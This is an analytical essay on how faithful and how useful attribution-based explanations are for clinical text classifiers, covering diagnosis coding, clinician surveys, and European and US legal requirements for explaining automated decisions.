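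The same paper criticises SHAP and calls LIME unstable, but it didn't test SHAP or measure how much LIME's scores vary between runs. Yang and colleagues' figures for KernelSHAP on restaurant reviews are better evidence of instability, though they don't come from clinical text.

### Grouping words into phrases and concepts

Şerbetci and colleagues turned token scores into phrase scores. Their 72,680 applications came with notes by assessors, and the model predicted the official level of need, both overall and in areas of life such as mobility and memory. They processed the attributions in three steps:

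1. Add up the scores of the tokens in each word.
2. Leave out common words, and average the scores over phrases of one to three words.
3. Combine each phrase's scores across all the documents, favouring phrases that matter mainly for one area of life.

This produced readable phrases such as "short-term memory patchy" and "personal hygiene". One of the researchers checked the top 20 phrases for each prediction task and judged 87% of those from integrated gradients to be relevant and in the right area, compared with 86% from relevance propagation and 75% from the best version of the word-counting model.

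However, when the researchers removed tokens in the order of the combined ranking from integrated gradients, the model's predictions worsened about as much as when they removed tokens at random. The phrases that looked best to a human reader were therefore a poor guide to which tokens the predictions depended on. Relevance propagation did much better than integrated gradients when the researchers removed the highest-scoring tokens from individual documents.

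Grouping didn't solve the problem of negation. In one set of cases where the model had overestimated a person's need for care, the top phrase was "not", which occurred 1,886 times, but the list didn't show what each "not" referred to. The choice and order of steps also matter. Adding SHAP's scores for the invented note "no pain" gives the correct total of +0.10, but averaging them gives +0.05, and software that first discards "no" as a common word leaves "pain" with +0.35.

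A model can use signals that don't belong to any phrase. With every token removed, the care model still had an F1 score of about 0.35, which Şerbetci and colleagues attribute to text length.

*Beyond Label Attention* (2024) groups by concept instead of by neighbouring words. It describes a dictionary of features, each meant to represent one concept inside the model, and uses it to interpret highlighted tokens that seem medically irrelevant. The paper reports that the features revealed a hidden meaning for more than 90% of these tokens, which is plausible because a token's vector also carries information from the words around it. But people can find a meaning for almost anything after the fact, so the more important result is that changing the features changed the model's behaviour.

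### Diagnosis coding

Hospital coders read the record of each stay and assign it codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). These codes help determine how much the hospital is paid. Highlighted text suits this job better than most clinical tasks, because a coder can quickly check whether a phrase supports a code, and an insurer who questions a bill can ask to see the phrase.

In 2018, Mullenbach and colleagues gave each medical code its own attention weights. The highlights for kidney failure could then differ from those for an irregular heartbeat, whereas an ordinary attention map is the same for every output. *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (2022) reports that studies like this one typically collected fewer than 100 judgements from clinicians. For the 2022 paper, six professional coders and two people without coding experience rated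 the highlighted evidence. They rated it only for codes that both of the models being compared had predicted, which left out the cases where the models disagreed and a coder would most need help.

*MDACE* (2023), the collection that Beckh and colleagues analysed, made larger tests possible. It includes these examples of what coders marked and what attention highlighted, before and after researchers trained the attention weights on the coders' markings:

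| Code | Marked by coders | Ordinary attention | Attention trained on markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | "Atrial fibrillation" | "Atrial" | "Atrial fibrillation" |
| Acute kidney failure | "Acute Renal Failure" | "Renal", "creatinine" | "Acute Renal Failure", "renal failure" |
| Abnormal coagulation profile | "Supratherapeutic INR" | "INR" | "INR", "Supratherapeutic INR" |
| Aortic valve disorders | "aortic stenosis" | "Sj" | "Sj", "Aortic" |

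Ordinary attention often highlighted words in the right place, but too few of them. "INR", a measure of blood clotting, doesn't by itself show that the result was abnormal. "Creatinine" isn't what the coders marked, but it makes medical sense, since doctors use it to assess kidney function. "Sj" looks like noise, though it could be short for St. Jude, a make of artificial heart valve.

Training on marked evidence requires experts to mark it. Edin and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, report explanations of comparable or better quality without it. Some of their models had extra training to make them less sensitive to irrelevant tokens. Their attribution method, AttInGrad, combines two familiar quantities:

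score of a token = attention weight × length of (embedding × gradient)

Beckh and colleagues report that AttInGrad had done better than other methods based on gradients or altered text in tests of both faithfulness and plausibility. But AttInGrad multiplies two numbers that can't be negative, so it can't show that "no history of" counted against a code.

Beckh and colleagues then compared AttInGrad's highlights with coders' markings in 61 discharge summaries. With the best model, which was trained on marked evidence, the highlights included at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases. Exact matches were much rarer. One correct token may direct a coder to the right sentence, but it is a weak standard for justifying a bill. For example, "Renal" would count as a match for "Acute Renal Failure" without showing that the failure was acute.

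Some apparent misses were probably correct, because in about half the cases with no match, the highlighted words meant the same as the marked ones but appeared elsewhere in the document. But the two researchers who checked this had only basic medical knowledge and didn't look at the context, so they could have counted "hypertension" as a match even if it came from a sentence about the patient's mother.

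The coders' markings aren't a perfect standard either. One team marked enough evidence to justify each code, and another marked all the evidence it found. For 331 codes that both teams gave to the same notes, the first team's evidence was strictly contained in the second's only 55 times. This could understate their agreement if identical markings didn't count as contained, but experts evidently differ about which words justify a code.

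Beckh and colleagues also found that models were more likely to be wrong when the explanation contained few words. They measured how many of the coders' codes the models found, so the errors were missing codes. A coder reviewing the software's suggestions could not use short explanations to spot these errors, because the coder would never see an explanation for a code the software had failed to suggest.

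Hospitals have little experience with these explanations. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 studies published from 2020 to 2025. Only 11 reported an explanation method, most often attention or extracted passages. Three had reached pilot testing and none had reached routine use. The review's quality score gave full marks for explainability to any study that reported a method, whether or not anyone had tested the method's faithfulness. The review also excluded work on the older ICD-9 codes, which Beckh and colleagues used in their experiments.

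### Asking a language model for the scores

Because LIME and SHAP need many runs of a model, researchers have asked whether a chatbot could estimate the scores. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on a classifier that judges whether published medical studies are methodologically rigorous. They gave GPT-4o a tool that masks chosen tokens and returns the classifier's new output. GPT-4o masked each token separately, then tried 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten rounds, and finally scored each token.

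Zhou and colleagues tested faithfulness on 200 studies by masking tokens in order of their scores. They measured how far the probability moved, on average, in the direction the scores predicted.

| Source of the scores | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP, with grouped tokens | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, shown the tokens | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o, shown only their positions | 0.025 |

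GPT-4o's scores were also almost unrelated to the others, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.03. The correlation between SHAP and integrated gradients was 0.37, so even two equally successful methods often disagreed about individual tokens. Both gave high scores to words that bear on a study's rigour, such as "randomized" and "blind". GPT-4o treated "pilot" as a sign of rigour, contrary to the human reviewers' criteria.

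GPT-4o failed to produce faithful attributions even though its prompt contained enough information to do so. The prompt included the result of leaving out each token, and subtracting these results from the original output would have given ordinary leave-one-out scores. SHAP needed only 86 altered versions of a 512-token text, far fewer than GPT-4o had. Reversing the signs of GPT-4o's scores made them worse. GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per study.

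The experiment used a 2024 version of GPT-4o and one set of instructions. A newer model might do better, perhaps by writing a program to do the subtraction, but a hospital could run such a program without a chatbot. The classifier processed research papers, which contain fewer abbreviations and fragments than patient notes.

### The explanations clinicians preferred

Clinicians may still like explanations that a language model writes for another model's predictions. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 American clinicians, including 25 nurses and three doctors. Each saw four examples of explanations for a BERT-type model that reads intensive-care admission notes and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital.

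| Explanation | How Hou and Wang produced it | Clinicians who ranked it first | Frequent comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | GPT-4 wrote reasons for and against the predicted outcome | 15 | Intuitive (16), accurate (15) |
| LIME | Two colours showed which outcome each word supported | 12 | Matched their own thinking (14) |
| Similar patients | Software retrieved three past patients with the predicted outcome | Not stated | Needed better quality (14), clinically helpful (7) |
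| Attention | One colour marked the 30% of words with the highest weights | 0 | Irrelevant highlights (21) |

Clinicians approved when LIME highlighted "intubated" and "unresponsive". They complained when attention highlighted words like "of" and "with", which one clinician called "random". Highlighting 30% of a 1,000-word note would mark 300 words, so some irrelevant ones are inevitable. It is unclear from the complaints whether attention misrepresented the model or the model really used those words.

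The free-text rationales have a more serious problem, which is that GPT-4 hadn't made the prediction it was explaining. Hou and Wang gave it the note and the predicted outcome and asked for the main reasons on each side. If the predictive model had predicted death because of the name of a ward, GPT-4 could still have written convincingly about the patient's ventilator. LIME's highlights at least come from running the model that made the prediction. Hou and Wang acknowledge that researchers question how well explanations from a separate model reflect the original.

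A similar objection applies to the retrieved patients. More clinicians reported increased trust from these than from LIME or attention, but the software retrieved only patients who had the predicted outcome. If the model wrongly predicted that someone would die, the doctor would see three similar patients who had died.

The model was right for about 88% of the patients in its test data. Always predicting survival would have been right for about 90%, but would have missed every patient who died, and the model identified some of them. The survey didn't test whether any of the explanations helped clinicians notice the model's mistakes. Hou and Wang had also removed examples with obviously incorrect or irrelevant information, which a hospital couldn't do for every new patient.

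The survey is good evidence of what clinicians prefer and how explanations might fit into their work. One clinician wanted highlights when time was short and written reasons otherwise. Others asked for confidence levels or thought the rationales could help staff talk to patients. These answers can guide the design of a display, but they can't establish that the explanations are faithful to the model or make decisions safer, because the clinicians couldn't see how the model worked and nobody measured their decisions. In the decision experiments, explanations sometimes raised doctors' confidence without improving their accuracy, so the increased confidence that 18 clinicians attributed to free-text rationales may be a risk.

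### When explanations of an alert conflict

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about explanations that disagree. They used a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Its explanations list three factors, such as vital signs, rather than words in a note.

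In one scenario, the first method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm as the main factor, and the second method didn't list it. In the other, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently. The participants weren't very concerned, as long as the alert was accurate. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", and then work out what was wrong with the patient.

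This attitude makes sense for an alert, because the alert sends someone to examine the patient, and that examination is a check that doesn't depend on the explanation. A mortality estimate can't be checked this way at the time, so clinicians who had to act on one might care more about a conflict.

The participants' condition is also hard to apply in practice, because a nurse who receives an alert doesn't yet know whether it is correct. She can rely on the tool's past record, if the hospital has kept one, but that doesn't settle whether this alert is right. Because every alert in the scenarios was correct, the interviews can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm, when the conflict might be a useful warning or might just waste their time.

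Only three participants explicitly said that different explanations could lead to the same decision, and three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. A senior doctor quoted on both points could think of many cases where different evidence supported the same conclusion, but he also said that information out of context could make him less certain.

A junior doctor raised a problem more relevant to accountability. He expected clinicians to use such tools as "bargaining chips" with each other, because colleagues would trust data in black and white over someone's intuition. If he is right, a doctor could cite whichever explanation supported her side of an argument, and a nurse with well-founded doubts might find it harder to object.

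## What the law asks of an explanation, and how it affects the right to challenge

Clinicians can set aside an explanation they find unhelpful, but a person refused a loan or a phone contract depends on what the law requires the company to tell them. In the European Union, the main legal purpose of the company's explanation is to let the person contest the decision.

### A refused phone contract

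Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

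The leading ruling on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

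The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a failure to explain it. The Court added that the Austrian judges could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

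Suppose an insurer automatically refuses anyone whose risk score is above 0.15, and the model gives the invented note "no pain" a score of 0.20. SHAP's scores for the two words don't tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. The model gives an empty note 0.10, so the insurer would have accepted her if the note had said nothing about pain. Knowing this gives her something to dispute, because a statement that she has no pain shouldn't count against her.

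CK's case also shows why a faithful attribution may not be enough. The information she received suggested very good credit standing, but the operator had refused her because of the assessment it used. An accurate attribution for the favourable score would have explained the wrong result. The Court held that if the two results did differ, the agency had to explain the difference.

The Austrian judges had asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was true. Their expert proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court did not require such a list. If a company says the necessary information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see.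 A national law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

### When a person makes the final decision

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a hospital could argue that it doesn't apply when a doctor considers a risk score and then decides. The Court weakened this argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which treated a credit score as itself a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. Article 22 probably still doesn't cover the decision of a doctor who actually weighs the score against other evidence.

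The EU's AI Act reaches some of these cases. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, who use them.

| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems | What an attribution could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions | A tool for interpreting outputs, if the instructions describe its settings and limits |
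| 14 | The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, stay alert to overreliance, and override it | Help with interpretation, though highlights may also make a wrong output more convincing |
| 86 | The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements to an affected person who asks | Possibly some of the main elements, but not the system's role |

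Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires SHAP or any other particular method. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, after lawmakers postponed them. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

Before the EU AI Act was adopted, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, described its right to an explanation as more explicit than the GDPR's. The right isn't limited to fully automated decisions, but it covers only the uses listed in the Act, except critical infrastructure. Those uses include credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. The list doesn't include software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient might have a right to an explanation of a triage decision but not of a treatment recommendation. An adequate explanation of a triage decision would also have to say how much the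 nurse relied on the model's score and whether she could depart from it, which can't be calculated from the model.

### The Dutch authority's draft

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), opened a consultation on 31 pages of draft guidance about explaining automated decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), it requires two forms of explanation:

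1. A general explanation, usually before any decision, covers the categories of personal data the organisation may process and the overall weight of each factor.
2. A specific explanation, on request, covers the data used in that person's case, the weight of each factor, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data relate to the decision.

PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site, reports that the organisation normally has one month to answer a request and can take two more if the case is complex. The draft recommends presenting the answer in layers, starting with the decision, its consequences and the person's rights. The rights need to be prominent because nearly two in five of the 1,480 Dutch residents in an AP survey didn't know they could ask for human intervention.

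The draft divides models by how easily people can explain them. Its simplest example predicts the price of a house in Groningen:

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area in square metres

In a simple model of house prices, a 60-square-metre house might cost €400,000, with each extra square metre adding €5,000. Such models are linear, contain few interacting factors, and are monotone, meaning that a factor always pushes the result in the same direction. A model that correctly interprets patient notes can't have these properties at the level of words, because "no" should lower the estimated risk in "no pain" and raise it in "no pulse".

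The AP's draft guidance presents SHAP and LIME as ways to make some complex models partly transparent, alongside comparisons that show which changes in the data would have led to a different outcome. But PPC Land reports that the AP also cites a study which found that no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough, so organisations may have to add information. For opaque models, the AP currently considers no technique sufficient. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) includes large neural networks among these models and concludes that organisations using them are unlikely to meet their obligations under the GDPR. Organisations must find out before deployment whether they can explain their decisions.

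The AP's warning against treating a SHAP chart as compliance is sensible, but it may be stricter than the Court's ruling. Anyone who can run an opaque model can change one fact, run it again and truthfully report whether the decision changes. An applicant may learn what she needs to know from a few such tests if her credit application has only ten entries. But nobody can test every relevant change to a 2,000-word patient record, and a test that leaves out a crucial sentence could mislead. The AP's position is more convincing for long texts than for short forms.

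A language model's own explanation of its answer doesn't count either. If a model is asked for the square root of 9 and answers "3, because 3 times 3 is 9", it has justified the answer without describing how it was produced. The free-text reasons that many clinicians preferred in Hou and Wang's survey presumably wouldn't count either, since GPT-4 wrote them about another model's prediction.

The draft also rejects "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" as a reason for refusing a loan, and prefers a plain statement that the size of the requested loan mattered most. The plain version is easier to read, but it is still only an attribution, and the applicant doesn't learn what size of loan the bank would have approved. The AP also cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear. But KernelSHAP's scores can change from run to run, in which case leaving out such words would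 make the explanation sound more certain than the calculation justifies.

PPC Land describes a Finnish case in which a man asked why his loan application had been automatically rejected. He discovered that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. This explanation was useful because it told him what would have changed the result, which pointed directly to possible discrimination. A list of weights might have led him to the same suspicion, but he would still have needed someone to test it.

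The guidance isn't law, and the consultation closed on 26 May 2026. The AP planned to publish its final guidance later that year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's notice for a workshop the AP held at a privacy conference that month.

### What American rules ask of clinical software

Under a 2016 US statute, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device and so avoids review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly can't qualify for this exemption.

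The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits, how its logic works and how they validated it. Clinicians should also see the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unusual data. In an emergency, a clinician may not have time to review this information.

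A doctor can see from a highlight on "breathless" that the word raised a score, but not why breathlessness calls for the recommended treatment, which guideline supports it, or whether the developer tested the software on patients like hers. She needs that medical basis to reach her own conclusion, and even a faithful attribution may not contain any of it. Software that fails the condition can come under the FDA's rules for devices, though failing doesn't make it illegal. The condition also doesn't give patients a right to see anything.

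Some states have gone further. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, requires a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where feasible. The legislature later moved the law's start date from February to June 2026 and continued to debate changes. California's privacy regulations let people ask about the logic and outcome of significant automated decisions, and businesses must comply from January 2027.

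### What the Uber fine turned on

In August 2026, the AP fined Uber €824.99 million. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. The AP considered these to be automated decisions because no human took part in them.

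The ratings rule, at least, was easy to understand. Highlighting the worst reviews would have shown a driver why Uber had blocked him, but it would not have given him access to a person who could unblock him. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports that the AP requires human review to be effective and capable of changing the outcome, so review by an employee who could only read out an explanation would not qualify.

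The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* also records a second finding, that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The case began with a complaint to the French authority in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final decision. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. If the fine survives the appeal, the drivers will have secured a substantial penalty through a collective complaint and a regulator's investigation, not through explanations of individual decisions.

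### When the explainer wants the decision to stand

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that attributions suit developers better than people who want to challenge a decision. Developers explain their own models to find faults, but a bank that explains a refusal to a customer usually wants the refusal to stand, while the customer wants to overturn it.

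Bordt and colleagues argue that because explanation methods conflict, the bank can choose which explanation to show, and the customer can't prove it wrong by producing a different one. They conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the law's aims where interests conflict. Someone with enough access to check an explanation properly could examine the model directly and wouldn't need the explanation.

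The evidence on how often methods disagree supports the first part of this argument. Even an honest employee who picks the most sensible-looking chart may favour the bank without meaning to. A model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations misleading.

One reply is that courts regularly deal with biased accounts. However detailed a company's description of an accident is, a court can order the company to disclose documents, hear the other side's expert and question witnesses. Similarly, a regulator could require logs, test results and the exact version of a model, and let an outside expert run it on altered inputs. If a bank said it would have approved a smaller loan, the expert could check by running the model once with the smaller amount.

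This answers the objection well for statements about what would have changed a decision. It works less well for a SHAP score, because the expert may confirm the arithmetic without learning whether the decision was fair. Bordt and colleagues' point also largely stands, since the check depends on the testing and documents rather than the explanation. Few people can afford an expert to dispute a €10 phone contract.

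Unequal access to results can prevent a challenge even when no complex model is involved. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes online job assessments in which the employer sees more detailed results than the applicant. The authority considers it difficult, if not impossible, for applicants to defend themselves against results they can't see.

### Fewer appeals

An explanation may also change whether people want to challenge a decision. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports an experiment in which researchers there and at Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. Participants rated their intention to appeal on a seven-point scale.

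| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute the effect to people feeling fairly treated. Feeling respected was the strongest factor and accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

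On a favourable reading, the explanations made the process fairer, and people who understood a ruling saw less reason to challenge it. Hopeless appeals take time and money without helping anyone. PPC Land reports that the AP also lists fewer unnecessary objections as a benefit of explaining decisions.

Metikoš (2025) argues in *A Procedural Sedative* that organisations choose what to explain and have an interest in explanations that calm people down instead of giving them grounds for a challenge. In his view, the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. He also expects companies to use the review of trade secrets to delay cases, because the authorities that must conduct it are already overwhelmed. For high-stakes cases, he would prefer models simple enough to interpret directly, with as much access as possible for outside critics. He hopes the Court will read such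 requirements into Article 86 of the AI Act, which it had not yet interpreted when he wrote.

Metikoš overstates the ruling when he writes that the Court excluded technical information such as the mathematical formula. The Court said only that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation by itself. It also required an account of the procedure "actually applied", so a false account would breach the GDPR. His practical objection still holds, because a person who cannot check the account may never discover that it is false.

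The experiment gives his interpretation some support. Learning only how the AI worked lowered participants' intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as learning how it had reached its recommendation (0.93 points). A general description can't reveal a mistake in a particular ruling, so most of the drop probably didn't come from participants checking their own case and finding it sound. They may have reasonably inferred that the system was reliable, but the AI was imaginary and had no record to justify that inference. The participants also had nothing at stake, and their average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale in every group.

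The announcement doesn't give separate results for right and wrong rulings, and comparing those would best distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose courts rule against 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and explanations reduce appeals from 60 to 45.

| | Appeals | Wrong rulings appealed | Share of appeals that deserve to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 12 of 20 | 20% |
| Explanation discourages everyone equally | 45 | 9 of 20 | 20% |
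| Explanation helps people recognise errors | 45 | 15 of 20 | 33% |

Trust could rise equally in both of the last two rows. A court that introduced explanations could compare the share of appeals that succeed before and after. If appeals became rarer but no more likely to succeed, the explanations would probably be discouraging people with good cases as much as people with bad ones.
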